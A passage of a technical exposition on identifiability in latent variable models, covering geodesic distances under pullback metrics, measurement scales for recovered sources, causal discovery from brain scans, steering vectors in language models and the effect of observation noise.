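Source values alone reveal little more than ranks, but the learned mixing function also shows how far an observation moves when a source changes. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring distances between data points along the surface that the mixing function traces in observation space, rather than trying to identify coordinates.

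The motivating example is a model of gene activity in brain cells, trained twice from scratch. Both runs grouped the cells into similar clusters, but the distances between clusters differed considerably. A biologist who used the first plot to judge how closely cell types are related might have reached a different conclusion from the second.

### Lengths along the surface

As in a variational autoencoder, call the learned mixing function f the decoder and its inputs latent variables. With two latent variables and a thousand pixels, the decoder's outputs form a two-dimensional surface in a thousand-dimensional space. A very short latent step ds moves the observation by J(s)·ds, where J(s) is the decoder's Jacobian. The squared length of that movement is

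|J(s)·ds|² = dsᵀ·G(s)·ds, with G(s) = J(s)ᵀ·J(s)

The matrix G(s) is the pullback metric. It converts latent steps at s into distances between observations. For a longer path γ(t) through the latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, we add up the short steps:

length = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ·G(γ(t))·γ′(t)) dt

This is the length of the decoded path. The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, where the path has to stay on the surface. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound on these lengths.)

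The construction is older than the proposal. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) calls it a standard tool for studying generative models and cites uses from 2014 onwards. Syrota and colleagues added the proof that the construction gives identifiable distances.

Take a single source and two observed variables, x = (s, s²), with s between 0 and 1. The observation moves by (1, 2s) per unit of s, so G(s) = 1 + 4s² and the length of the curve is

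∫ √(1 + 4s²) ds = 1.48

A second model uses t = e^s, which runs from 1 to 2.72, and the decoder (ln t, (ln t)²). Its pullback metric is (1 + 4(ln t)²)/t², and the length is

∫ √(1 + 4(ln t)²)/t dt = 1.48

The integrals agree because dt/t = ds.

| Part of the curve | Gap in s | Gap in t = e^s | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| s from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| s from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
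| Whole curve | 1 | 1.72 | 1.48 |

### Why equivalent models agree

Suppose that decoders f_a and f_b fit the same data perfectly, and let A(s) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(s)) be the transformation between their latent variables. Then f_b(A(s)) = f_a(s), so a path in the first latent space and its counterpart in the second decode to the same path of observations. The two paths therefore have the same length, and the shortest one in one model corresponds to the shortest one in the other. In terms of the metrics, the chain rule gives

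G_a(s) = J_A(s)ᵀ·G_b(A(s))·J_A(s)

where J_A is the Jacobian of A. Syrota and colleagues show that angles, areas, volumes and curvature agree for the same reason. So does the set of Fréchet means, the points with the smallest average squared distance to the data. There can be more than one: two data points at opposite ends of a circle have two midpoints, and different training runs may report different ones.

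The argument doesn't assume that A is elementwise. It also holds if A rotates the latent variables or mixes them in a more complicated way, so the result requires neither an auxiliary variable nor independent sources. An ordinary variational autoencoder can therefore supply distances even though it can't separate sources. But these distances are between whole observations and don't show which source is responsible for a difference.

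The theorem assumes that the decoder is smooth and injective, that its Jacobian has full column rank (so every small latent step changes the observation), and that the latent space is compact (closed and bounded). It also assumes that all decoders in the model have the same range, but the proof uses this only for two models that fit the same data. For those two, it holds automatically if their latent distributions leave no part of the latent space empty. Requiring the same range of every decoder would prevent a model from learning where the surface lies.

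The result adds little for nonlinear ICA with as many observed variables as sources. The "surface" is then a solid region of observation space. If the region is convex, the shortest path between two observations is a straight line, so the geodesic distance is the ordinary distance between them, which can be computed without a model. The same is true of normalizing flows with as many latent as observed variables, although Syrota and colleagues list flows among the models that meet their assumptions. The method is more useful when there are many more observed variables than sources, as with images.

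### Straight lines in the latent space

Most analysts compute the Euclidean distance between latent points, which takes much less computation. Syrota and colleagues argue that this distance is identifiable only if the decoder's surface is flat. They prove that if latent distances are proportional to distances along the surface, the pullback metric is the same everywhere, so its derivatives vanish and the surface has zero curvature. A rolled-up sheet of paper counts as flat in this sense, because rolling doesn't change distances along the sheet. A dome does not, because it can't be flattened without distorting some distances, as happens in every flat map of the Earth.

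The proof starts by equating latent distance with distance along the surface, which limits what it establishes. In the models of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, the analyst fixes the source distributions for several environments in advance. The data then determine every latent point, and so the Euclidean distance between any two, even if the surface is a dome. Euclidean distances can therefore be identifiable when the surface is curved, although they match distances along the surface only if it is flat.

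Flatness is not enough either. The curve x = (s, s²) is flat in this sense because we can straighten it without stretching it, yet the gap between its ends was 1 in one model and 1.72 in the other. The model must also use a coordinate that measures length along the curve. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) takes this approach by training the decoder towards a Euclidean latent geometry. If the true surface is curved, such a decoder has to give up some fit or some flatness.

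### Thirty retrained models

To test whether geodesic distances are more stable in practice, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and chose 100 random pairs of test images, the same pairs for every model. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the distance across models divided by its mean. They did this for two datasets:

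| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits, three classes | Celebrity faces |
| Latent variables | 2 | 64 |
| Decoder | Injective by design | Not guaranteed to be injective |
| t-statistic | −8.64 | −22.33 |
| Printed p-value | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On both datasets, the coefficients for geodesic distances had a lower mean and a smaller spread than those for Euclidean distances.

Syrota and colleagues state their null hypothesis as geodesic distances varying *less* than Euclidean ones. A p-value of 1.00 then means only that the test found no reason to reject this claim, which is not the "strong evidence" for it that they report. The null hypothesis should have been that geodesic distances vary at least as much. Geodesic distances had the lower average coefficient, so the negative t-statistics are evidence against that hypothesis, and with 100 pairs even −8.64 corresponds to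 a p-value below one in a billion. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because all 100 coefficients come from the same 30 models and so aren't independent, but geodesic distances clearly varied less between training runs.

The distances still varied. The theorem predicts a coefficient of zero for models that fit perfectly, so the remaining variation reflects imperfect training and imperfect searches for the shortest path.

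Stability also doesn't make a distance informative. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two test photographs never changes when someone retrains a model, because no model is involved. Syrota and colleagues mention an even less informative example, a distance that equals 1 for any two different points. On CelebA, the images along a geodesic looked much like those along a straight latent line, so the experiment is better evidence that geodesic distances are reproducible than that geodesics are more meaningful than straight lines.

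### Which distance between observations?

The lengths depend on how we measure distance in observation space. Suppose the second sensor in the curve example reports in units a tenth as large, so that x = (s, 10s²). The curve now has length 10.1 instead of 1.48. Relative lengths change too: the second half was 1.6 times as long as the first and is now 2.9 times as long.

Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes it easier to choose how to measure distance, and that stating the choice openly makes an analysis more transparent. This works well if all the variables share a unit, but not for film clips, where someone has to decide how large a change in the soundtrack counts as much as a given change in the picture.

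Distances measured in a shared unit can still be misleading. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that a pullback metric inherits the limitations of pixel-wise distance. Using the internal features of a standard image classifier instead of pixels introduces a different weakness, because tiny changes to an image can alter those features drastically. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) notes that the results also depend on the decoder's training task, such as reconstruction or classification.

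*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) measures steps in data space by how far they move the output of a pretrained encoder. The lengths therefore depend on the arbitrary scale of the encoder's outputs, a dependence that Syrota and colleagues wanted to avoid. For example, cubing one output would change the lengths.

The Fisher–Rao metric, one of the options in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025), doesn't require a choice of sensor units. It applies to decoders with noisy outputs, and under it a step is long if the outputs before and after are easy to tell apart. For small steps it agrees with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't change when a sensor is rescaled. The lengths depend on the noise model instead. If the noise is Gaussian with the same fixed variance in every variable, the divergence reduces to the squared Euclidean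 distance, so an analyst who uses Euclidean distance is in effect treating equal errors in all variables as equally likely.

### Crossings and computing time

If the decoder isn't injective, two latent points can produce the same observation. On a figure eight, for example, the observation at the crossing has two positions along the curve, and its distance to any other observation depends on which position we use. Syrota and colleagues checked that the CelebA decoder's Jacobian had full rank, but a figure eight would also pass this check, which rules out only local folds, where neighbouring latent points collapse together. They take the CelebA result as a sign that the method can still help when the decoder isn't injective, and they leave a proof for such decoders to future work.

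Geodesics also take a lot of computation, because each distance requires a search for the shortest path. Syrota and colleagues start with a straight line between two latent points and add a cubic spline, a flexible curve that is zero at both ends. They decode a series of points along the path and adjust the spline to minimise the sum of squared distances between neighbouring outputs. This sum approximates the path's energy, and a path of least energy is also a shortest path, travelled at constant speed.

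The decoded points are enough to estimate the length without any Jacobians. On the curve x = (s, s²), one straight segment from end to end gives 1.414, two give 1.460 and four give 1.474, approaching the true length of 1.479. In their experiments, Syrota and colleagues also trained an ensemble of eight decoders and decoded neighbouring points with randomly chosen members. Where the decoders disagree, usually because they had little data there, the path gets longer, so the search avoids those regions.

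Methods that need the metric itself face a different difficulty, the amount of computation required. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) describes computing all of the Jacobian's singular values, its stretching factors in different directions, as intractable for high-dimensional latent spaces and estimates only the largest ones. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) uses a variant of the metric that avoids recomputing the Jacobian at every point.

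### No single unit for a source

It would be convenient if these lengths also provided a unit for each source. Suppose that an auxiliary variable has already separated the sources, and consider a lamp with brightness b and hue θ, recorded by a red and a green sensor:

x_1 = b·cos θ
x_2 = b·sin θ

The pullback metric has diagonal entries 1 and b², and zeros elsewhere. Changing the hue from 0 to 1 at constant brightness therefore moves the readings a distance of 1 if b = 1, but 4 if b = 4. Every equivalent model gives these two lengths, so both are invariants, but a hue step from 0 to 1 has no single length because the distance depends on the brightness.

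The geodesic distance doesn't help, because the shortest path between two lamps that differ only in hue doesn't keep the brightness constant. For b = 4, this path is the straight line between the two readings, which has length 3.84 and passes through the readings of slightly dimmer lamps.

An analyst can still define a scale by convention, for example by measuring every hue step on a lamp of median brightness or by averaging each step's length over all the lamps in the data. All equivalent models would then give the same scale, but a different reference lamp or collection of lamps could change it.

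A source has a natural unit of length if the size of its effect on the observations doesn't depend on the other sources. This is true when the decoder adds separate contributions, f(s) = a(s_1) + b(s_2), because a step in s_1 then moves the observation equally far at every value of s_2. It would be true of film clips if loudness affected only the soundtrack and brightness only the picture. After choosing a distance between soundtracks, the analyst could measure a change in loudness by the length of the path the soundtrack follows during that change. Only the direction and starting point of the loudness scale would remain undetermined.

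## What a recovered coordinate does and does not tell an interpreter

An analyst can use lengths in observation space to measure how much two clips differ. An interpreter usually wants to do something simpler, such as say that one scene is brighter than another or brighten a scene by a chosen amount. Such statements and edits can be checked using Xi and Bloem-Reddy's notion of an identifiable task, which requires that two research groups with equivalent models reach the same answer.

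### Three tasks in two laboratories

A task in this sense has two parts. A selection rule picks one or more points in the latent space, possibly using the model and the observations. An output rule then turns the model, the observations and the chosen points into a result, such as a new clip or the outcome of a statistical test.

Suppose a laboratory in Oslo and one in Lima have equivalent models of the same film clips. Oslo's coordinate for brightness is brightness itself, and Lima's is −ln(brightness). Their loudness coordinates agree.

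If both laboratories set the brightness coordinate to 1, Oslo generates a clip with brightness 1 and Lima generates one with brightness 0.37. Lima would have to set its coordinate to 0 to match Oslo's clip, because the number 1 has meaning only within a particular model. Researchers set coordinates in this way when they attach a causal model to the sources and simulate an intervention that forces a source to some value.

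Shifting a coordinate by a fixed amount fails too, as the earlier example with a logarithmic scale showed. On Lima's reversed scale, adding 1 even darkens the clip. To see why only a constant shift between the scales avoids this, let f_a and f_b be their mixing functions and A the transformation from Oslo's sources to Lima's, so that f_a(s) = f_b(A(s)). Let e_k be the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Both laboratories shift source k by δ, and their clips match if

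f_a(s + δ·e_k) = f_b(A(s) + δ·e_k)

The left side equals f_b(A(s + δ·e_k)). Since f_b is one-to-one, we can remove it from both sides:

A(s + δ·e_k) = A(s) + δ·e_k

Now start at some reference point s_0 and move to any other point s by changing one source at a time. Each change adds the same amount to A(s) as to s, so

A(s) = A(s_0) + (s − s_0)

This is a translation, which moves every point by the same vector. Agreement on every clip, source and shift therefore rules out the stretched scales, sign flips and reordered sources that the general theorems allow.

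Agreement on shifts of only one size would prove much less. The function s + 0.1·sin(2πs) is increasing, and adding 1 before or after applying it gives the same result. If this function converted one laboratory's scale to another's, the two laboratories would agree on every shift of 1 but disagree on most shifts of 0.5.

Papers on representation learning often show a row of images generated by raising one coordinate in equal steps. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that this is a shift task, and so is not identifiable for most models. The row can still show which feature the coordinate controls, but how much that feature changes from one image to the next depends on the model.

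Testing for independence is a task that both laboratories can share, because a one-to-one change of scale preserves independence.

### Six statements about brightness

The same check applies to claims an interpreter might make from a recovered coordinate. The table covers the case where an auxiliary variable has separated the sources, brightness has no gaps in its range, and nothing else restricts its scale.

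| Statement | Verdict | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "These two scenes are equally bright" | Justified | Nothing further |
| "This one is brighter" | Not yet | One pair of scenes whose order is known |
| "Twice as bright" | Not justified | A scale known up to a multiplier |
| "Halfway between" | Not justified | A scale known up to a multiplier and a shift |
| "Zero brightness" | Not justified | A scene known to be black |
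| "Coordinate 1 in both runs" | Not justified | A comparison of both runs on the same clips |

Exact equality is rare in real data, and scenes that are almost equally bright on one scale may not be on another. Brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as 1.0 and 1.1, but on Lima's scale the gaps are 0.69 and 0.10. An interpreter can instead report how many of the clips lie between the two scenes, since a monotone change of scale does not change that number.

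Four clips with brightness 1, 2, 4 and 8 illustrate the other comparisons. Their coordinates in Lima are 0, −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. The brightest clip is twice as bright as the next, but its coordinate is only 1.5 times the next clip's. The midpoint between the clips with brightness 1 and 4 is 2.5 on Oslo's scale, whereas the midpoint of their Lima coordinates corresponds to a brightness of 2. Zero also has a different meaning in each laboratory. In Lima it marks a clip with brightness 1, and complete darkness has no finite coordinate.

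Two training runs can produce their coordinates in different orders, but an analyst can match them without knowing the true sources. She passes the same clips through both models and computes the rank correlation between every coordinate in one run and every coordinate in the other. If both models recover the sources perfectly, each coordinate has a correlation of 1 or −1 with exactly one coordinate in the other run, and the sign shows whether the two increase in the same direction.

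### A name, a direction, an origin, a unit and a shape

The verdicts differ because a recovered coordinate lacks several things, and some are much cheaper to supply than others.

A recovered coordinate comes without a name. The theorems guarantee that it depends on one source, but not that this source matches what people mean by a word like "brightness". To name it, an interpreter has to look at clips with high and low values, or compare the coordinate with labels, and could still confuse two properties that look alike in those clips.

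A single comparison is enough to determine the direction of a recovered coordinate. For example, if a coordinate tracks brightness and someone can see that one scene is brighter than another, the order of their coordinate values shows whether higher values mean brighter or darker scenes for every other pair.

Two measurements are enough to fix the origin and unit of a scale if its shape is already known. Suppose that brightness must equal a·t + c, where t is the recovered coordinate. If a clip with t = 0 has brightness 1 and a clip with t = 2 has brightness 4, then a = 1.5 and c = 1, and the formula gives the brightness of every other clip.

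The shape is the hardest part to determine because it is a whole function. No finite number of measurements determines it exactly, but a few can put firm limits on a clip's brightness. If clips with brightness 2 and 4 have coordinates −0.69 and −1.39, then a clip at −1.00 must have a brightness between 2 and 4, whatever the shape of the scale between those points. (On Lima's scale it is 2.72.) Measuring one more clip, with brightness 3 and coordinate −1.10, narrows the range to between 2 and 3.

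Psychologists met a similar problem when they tried to measure sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact:

| Scale | Changes it tolerates | Statement it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | "Equally bright" |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | "Brighter" |
| Interval | A positive multiplier and a shift | "Halfway between" |
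| Ratio | A positive multiplier | "Twice as bright" |

Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, so 20 degrees is halfway between 10 and 30 but not twice as hot as 10. Length is on a ratio scale.

A coordinate recovered under the general theorems falls between the nominal and ordinal scales. An interpreter can tell whether one value lies between two others, but not which of two values is greater, because the coordinate's direction is unknown. Once the direction is known, the scale is ordinal. If the source is Gaussian with changing mean and variance, and the model assumes this, the coordinate is on an interval scale except for its direction. For the gamma family, Sorrenson and colleagues found that only a positive multiplier remains undetermined, so the coordinate is on a ratio scale.

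These labels mean less here than they did for Stevens, who tied each kind of scale to an operation that someone can carry out, such as checking that two intervals are equal. In nonlinear ICA, intervals of brightness count as equal only because of the assumed distribution, without anyone comparing them.

### Causes and effects in the hippocampus

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem and colleagues used iVAE to look for causal relations between brain regions, an application that doesn't need any of these scales. They followed an approach that Monti and others had developed with time-contrastive learning.

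For two regions with activity x_1 and x_2, suppose that the first influences the second:

x_1 = f_1(n_1)
x_2 = f_2(x_1, n_2)

The disturbances n_1 and n_2 stand for everything else that affects each region. They are independent, so we can treat them as sources and the two equations as a mixing function. After recovering the disturbances, the method tests each region against each of them. If the causal direction is right, the results should be:

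| | n_1 | n_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | Dependent | Independent |
| x_2 | Dependent | Dependent |

Stretching or reversing a disturbance's scale changes none of these four entries. Reordering the disturbances swaps the columns, but the single "independent" entry stays in the row of x_1, so x_1 is still identified as the cause. That entry also determines the order, because the coordinate that is independent of the cause must be the effect's disturbance, and the remaining coordinate must be the cause's. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that causal discovery has a correct permutation in this sense, although ICA alone does not. It has one because the observed variables are labelled. An experimenter knows which region produced x_1, and the tests relate the unlabelled coordinates to x_1.

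The method reports a causal direction only if exactly one of the four tests fails to find dependence. Otherwise it reports that it found no acyclic causal relation, which typically happens when the unmixing has failed. This partly guards against interpreting bad recoveries.

The data came from one 45-year-old man, whose brain was scanned on 84 successive days. Each day's scan gave 518 measurements from six regions in and around the hippocampus, and the day served as the auxiliary variable. Khemakhem and colleagues compared the estimated influences with known anatomical connections. The networks from iVAE and time-contrastive learning overlapped considerably, and both contained influences between regions with no direct connection. iVAE's network had two of these, and both could be explained as indirect effects through another region, while those from time-contrastive learning could not be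 explained this way.

This is modest evidence, because an anatomical connection makes an influence possible without showing that it occurred, and the comparison concerns one person. Scale can also affect the tests because they use limited samples. Khemakhem and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares distances between values, so stretching a disturbance can change the result even though it doesn't change whether the variables are independent. Replacing the values with their percentiles before testing would remove this sensitivity.

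If the direction is right, we can also use the model to answer some questions about size. For example, we can hold one scan's recovered n_2 fixed and calculate what x_2 would have been if x_1 had been higher by a given amount. Every equivalent model gives the same answer, in the scanner's units, because any difference in the value of n_2 is offset by a matching change in f_2.

### Is the remaining freedom inconsequential?

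Khemakhem and colleagues write that the elementwise transformation "may be inconsequential in many applications". In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly call the unknown order, scale and sign in linear ICA "minor indeterminacies".

This is right for the brain scans and for many other uses. An analyst can sort clips by a source, find the clips ranked closest to a given one, or check whether a source varies with an outside measurement. A decision tree, which predicts by comparing values with thresholds, can divide its training clips in the same ways on any monotone scale.

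It is less convincing for effect sizes. Psychologists and medical researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. For the earlier Gaussian source, whose mean was 0 in one segment and 1 in another, d is 1. On the scale e^s, the means differ by 2.83 and the pooled standard deviation is 4.43, so d is 0.64. By the usual rules of thumb, one laboratory would report a large effect and the other a medium one. They could avoid this disagreement by agreeing on the direction and then reporting the probability that a value from one segment exceeds a value from the other.

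Regression coefficients have the same problem. In "One more unit of brightness raises the audience rating by 0.3", the size of the unit depends on the model. Comparing percentiles avoids this, as in "Clips at the 75th percentile of brightness have ratings 0.3 higher than clips at the 25th", because the ratings are observed and the distortion doesn't change the percentiles. Flipping the coordinate's sign would still reverse the direction of the difference.

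The remaining indeterminacy matters to anyone who needs to know how much a source changed. This includes people who want to control a system by turning a source up or down, which is now a common use of the theorems. People who only want to know which source changed can usually ignore it.

### Concepts in generative models

Language models represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers believe that some directions in the space of activations correspond to concepts such as formality or truthfulness. To steer a model, they take such a direction, called a steering vector, add a multiple of it to the activations, and observe how the output changes. The multiple is the strength of the intervention.

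Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find candidate directions. They rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that these features may be interpretable without being unique or identifiable. Several recent papers therefore add assumptions that make the concepts identifiable, though these assumptions differ in what they imply about the concepts' strength.

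Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, study models that generate images from text. They assume that concepts form a hierarchy with few connections and prove that each recovered concept is an invertible function of one true concept, though the order of the concepts remains unknown. They call this level of identifiability vital for "unambiguous interpretation and targeted control". It does support targeting, since a control for one concept leaves the others alone. But it doesn't establish how far to move the control for a given effect, because equal movements can change the concept by unequal amounts, and a setting from one model need not carry over to an equivalent one.

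For language models, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, start from an earlier theorem that leaves the same freedom. In their model, concepts influence each other within a token (a word or part of one) and from one token to the next. They also assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts. If two such models fit the same activations, the transformation from one model's concepts to the other's must be linear as well as elementwise, so it can only multiply each concept by a constant. Doubling an intervention therefore doubles the change in the concept, although the unit and sign remain unknown.

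The multipliers also affect the influences that the method estimates. Suppose that concept j influences concept i on the next token with coefficient B_ij. If we multiply concept i by d_i and concept j by d_j, the coefficient becomes

B_ij · d_i / d_j

If another concept's influence on concept i is 0.5, it becomes 5 when we measure concept i in units a tenth as large. Such rescaling doesn't change which concepts influence each other, but it can change how the influences rank by size. A concept's influence on its own next value stays the same because the scale factors cancel (d_i/d_i = 1).

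### How strong is a steering vector of strength 1?

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* proves a similar result for steering. Its method uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For example, two product descriptions might differ in colour, texture and appeal but describe the same object with the same shape. The autoencoder takes the difference between the two texts' activations and reconstructs it from as few concept changes as possible.

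The theorem assumes that the activations depend linearly on the concepts and that the sets of concepts that change are varied enough. It then guarantees recovery of the concept changes up to a permutation and a non-zero multiplier for each. Let z be a text's activations, M the matrix that turns its concepts c into activations, and v_k the k-th column of the decoder. For some concept j and an unknown multiplier λ,

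z + α·v_k = M·(c + α·λ·e_j)

A vector of strength α therefore changes one concept by α·λ. If λ is −0.5, a vector of strength 1 lowers the concept by half a unit. Another training run might give the same concept a λ of 3, in which case a vector of strength 1 would raise it by three units.

Dividing each learned column by its length partly resolves the ambiguity of scale. The columns that two perfect runs learn for the same concept are multiples of each other, so this division makes them identical except possibly in sign. An intervention of a given length in the space of activations is then the same in both runs, up to that sign. Different concepts still aren't comparable, because a movement of length 1 along one column might turn English into French, while a movement of the same length along another might barely alter the formality of a text.

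The experiments mostly test direction. On a dataset with correlated concepts, the method reached an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. On four real-world datasets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.82. Steering accuracy was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the true change in activations, which ignores their lengths.

One experiment did vary the strength. A model continued sentences about mostly male professions under steering, and the measure was the number of male and female pronouns in its output. The new vectors shifted the text towards female pronouns by strength 1.0, while GemmaScope's vectors needed higher strengths. This is evidence of a more effective direction only if the two sets of vectors have comparable lengths, because a longer vector in the same direction needs less strength to produce the same effect.

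### A scale made of probabilities

A different line of work gives the concept scale a meaning of its own. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat concepts as discrete, so that a text is either in French or not. They show that a language model trained to predict the next token has activations of approximately the form

activations = M·[log-probabilities of the concepts given the text] + constant

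The matrix M mixes the log-probabilities, so the theorem alone doesn't separate the concepts. But if two texts differ in a single concept, the difference between their activations reflects only that concept. Adding α times this difference to an activation changes the concept's log-probabilities by α times their difference between the two texts. For a concept with two values, this shifts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

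People therefore already use this unit. An intervention that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, and a probability of 0.9 to 0.985. The same intervention changes the probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. An experimenter who measured only probabilities might mistake this for a weaker steering vector.

The approximation becomes accurate as the text determines the concepts more completely. The probabilities then approach 0 or 1 and the log-odds grow without bound, so the scale is best justified where its values are most extreme.

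*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo the mixing and recover the log-probability of each concept value separately. Many solutions reproduce the same activations, so the method also assumes that only a few concept values are likely for any given text. A recovered value of zero means that the concept is certainly present, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, whereas in an ordinary sparse autoencoder zero means that the feature is absent. The method therefore applies its sparsity penalty to the probabilities, not to their logarithms.

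If sparsity leaves an unknown multiplier, as in the theorem for sparse shifts, the log-probability scale is not yet determined. Multiplying a log-probability by 2 squares the probability, so 0.5 would become 0.25. The probabilities of a concept's values must add up to 1, which would rule out such a multiplier, but an analyst can use this fact only after working out which coordinates are values of the same concept.

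### Different vectors with the same effect

The results so far concern vectors that match changes in the activations. A much larger class of steering vectors has the same effect on the output, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small interventions, adding α·v to the activations changes the output by approximately α·J·v, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations. If J·w = 0 for some w, then v and v + w have the same effect. The effect on the output therefore determines a steering vector only up to a multiplier and the addition of any such w.

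This is consistent with the theorem for sparse shifts, which uses the activations themselves as data. Adding v changes the activations differently from adding v + w, even if the output is the same, but someone who judges vectors only by the resulting text can't distinguish them.

The experiments support a weaker claim than the theory does. For five traits in two language models, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction perpendicular to the steering vector and scored the resulting texts with automatic classifiers. The average Cohen's d between texts with and without the addition was 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. But a random perpendicular direction need not satisfy J·w = 0, and the model's next-token scores show that it generally didn't. In the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, steering for formality moved these scores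 by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular direction moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular direction moved them further than the steering vector had. Adding the direction therefore left the trait at a similar level but changed the model's outputs.

If directions with J·w = 0 exist, the length of a steering vector is also a poor measure of its strength. Adding such a direction at right angles to v makes the vector longer but no more effective, so dividing by the length would weaken the part that affects the output. To avoid this, an experimenter comparing vectors from different methods can match them on a measured change in the output, such as the log-odds of a particular next word, and then compare their side effects.

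## Noise in the observations

Most of the theorems so far assume that an observation is exactly f(s), so that undoing f gives the source values. Real sensors add errors of their own, and the usual model for this is

x = f(s) + ε

where ε is random noise that doesn't depend on the sources. If we know the distribution of the noise, the data still determine f and the source distributions up to the same transformations as before. What we lose is the exact source value behind a single observation.

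### Dividing out the noise

The argument in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable v is the average of e^(iω·v) for each frequency ω, and it determines the distribution of v. When we add independent variables, their characteristic functions multiply. Writing z = f(s) for the noise-free observation, we get

φ_x(ω) = φ_z(ω)·φ_ε(ω)

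Suppose two models with the same noise distribution give the observations the same distribution for every value of u. In each model, the characteristic function of the observations is the product of the noise's characteristic function, φ_ε, and that of the noise-free observations. Dividing by φ_ε shows that the noise-free characteristic functions are equal wherever φ_ε isn't zero. If its zeros have measure zero, the functions are equal there too, because characteristic functions are continuous. The noise-free observations therefore have the same distribution in both models for every value of u, and the noiseless theorem applies to them.

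Suppose a sensor's readings are Gaussian with variance 5 and its noise is Gaussian with variance 1. At ω = 1, the characteristic functions are e^(−2.5) = 0.082 for the readings and e^(−0.5) = 0.607 for the noise. Their ratio is 0.135, or e^(−2), which is the value for a Gaussian with variance 4.

Gaussian noise always meets the condition because its characteristic function is never zero. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 also meets it, since sin(ω)/ω is zero only at isolated points. The condition fails for noise with density (1 − cos v)/(πv²), whose characteristic function is zero at every frequency above 1. If the characteristic functions of two distributions differ only at those frequencies, adding this noise makes the distributions identical.

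Xi and Bloem-Reddy require, more generally, that two noisy distributions agree if and only if the noise-free ones do. This also covers some noise that isn't additive. For example, if a sensor multiplies a positive signal by a random factor independent of the sources, taking logarithms turns the factor into additive noise.

Noise doesn't help to determine the scale of the sources either, because rescaling the sources and adjusting the mixing function f to compensate leaves f(s) unchanged.

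### One observation, many possible source values

Removing the noise from the distribution of x doesn't remove it from any particular x. In the sensor example, let the signal be the source itself, with mean zero. A reading of 2 could come from a source value of 2 with no error, or from a value of 1 with an error of 1. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

p(s | x, u) ∝ p(s | u)·p_ε(x − f(s))

The posterior distribution of the source here is Gaussian with mean 1.6 and variance 0.8, and adding any number of readings from other clips will not narrow it.

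Khemakhem and colleagues point out that the data determine the posteriors of the sources up to the same kind of indeterminacy as the sources themselves. If another model uses t = h(s), its posterior for t is the posterior for s transformed by h. Analysts often replace a posterior by its mean, but when h is nonlinear, the posterior mean of t is generally not h applied to the posterior mean of s.

Suppose two clips have posteriors N(0, 1) and N(0.2, 0.1), where the second number is the variance. The variances can differ because a source value is easier to estimate where f is steep. A second laboratory uses the scale e^s.

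| | Mean of s | Median of s | Mean of e^s | Median of e^s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0 | 0 | 1.65 | 1 |
| Second clip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.22 |

The second clip has the higher posterior mean on the scale of s, but the first has the higher mean on the scale of e^s, because exponentiation stretches the upper end of the first clip's wide posterior. Ranking clips by posterior mean is therefore not an identifiable task, even when both laboratories agree on the direction of the scale.

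The medians keep their order on every increasing scale, and a decreasing scale reverses the whole order. Other percentiles are harder to compare because a reversal exchanges the 90th and the 10th. In this example, the first clip has the higher 90th percentile and the second has the higher 10th. The laboratories can also report the probability that the second clip's source value exceeds the first's, which is 0.58 on every increasing scale.

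The problem remains when the encoder returns a Gaussian for each observation, even though a Gaussian's mean and median are equal. If the true posterior is Gaussian for s, it is skewed for e^s, and the centre of the Gaussian that best approximates the skewed posterior need not be that posterior's median.

Posterior means also fail to preserve independence. Take two independent Gaussian sources and two sensors with independent Gaussian noise, all with mean zero and variance 1:

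x_1 = s_1 + s_2 + ε_1
x_2 = s_2 + ε_2

If we know this model exactly, the posterior means are 0.4·x_1 − 0.2·x_2 for s_1 and 0.2·x_1 + 0.4·x_2 for s_2. Their correlation is still 0.41, although the sources are independent. In causal discovery with noisy sensors, an independence test on posterior means can therefore find dependence that comes only from the noise.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

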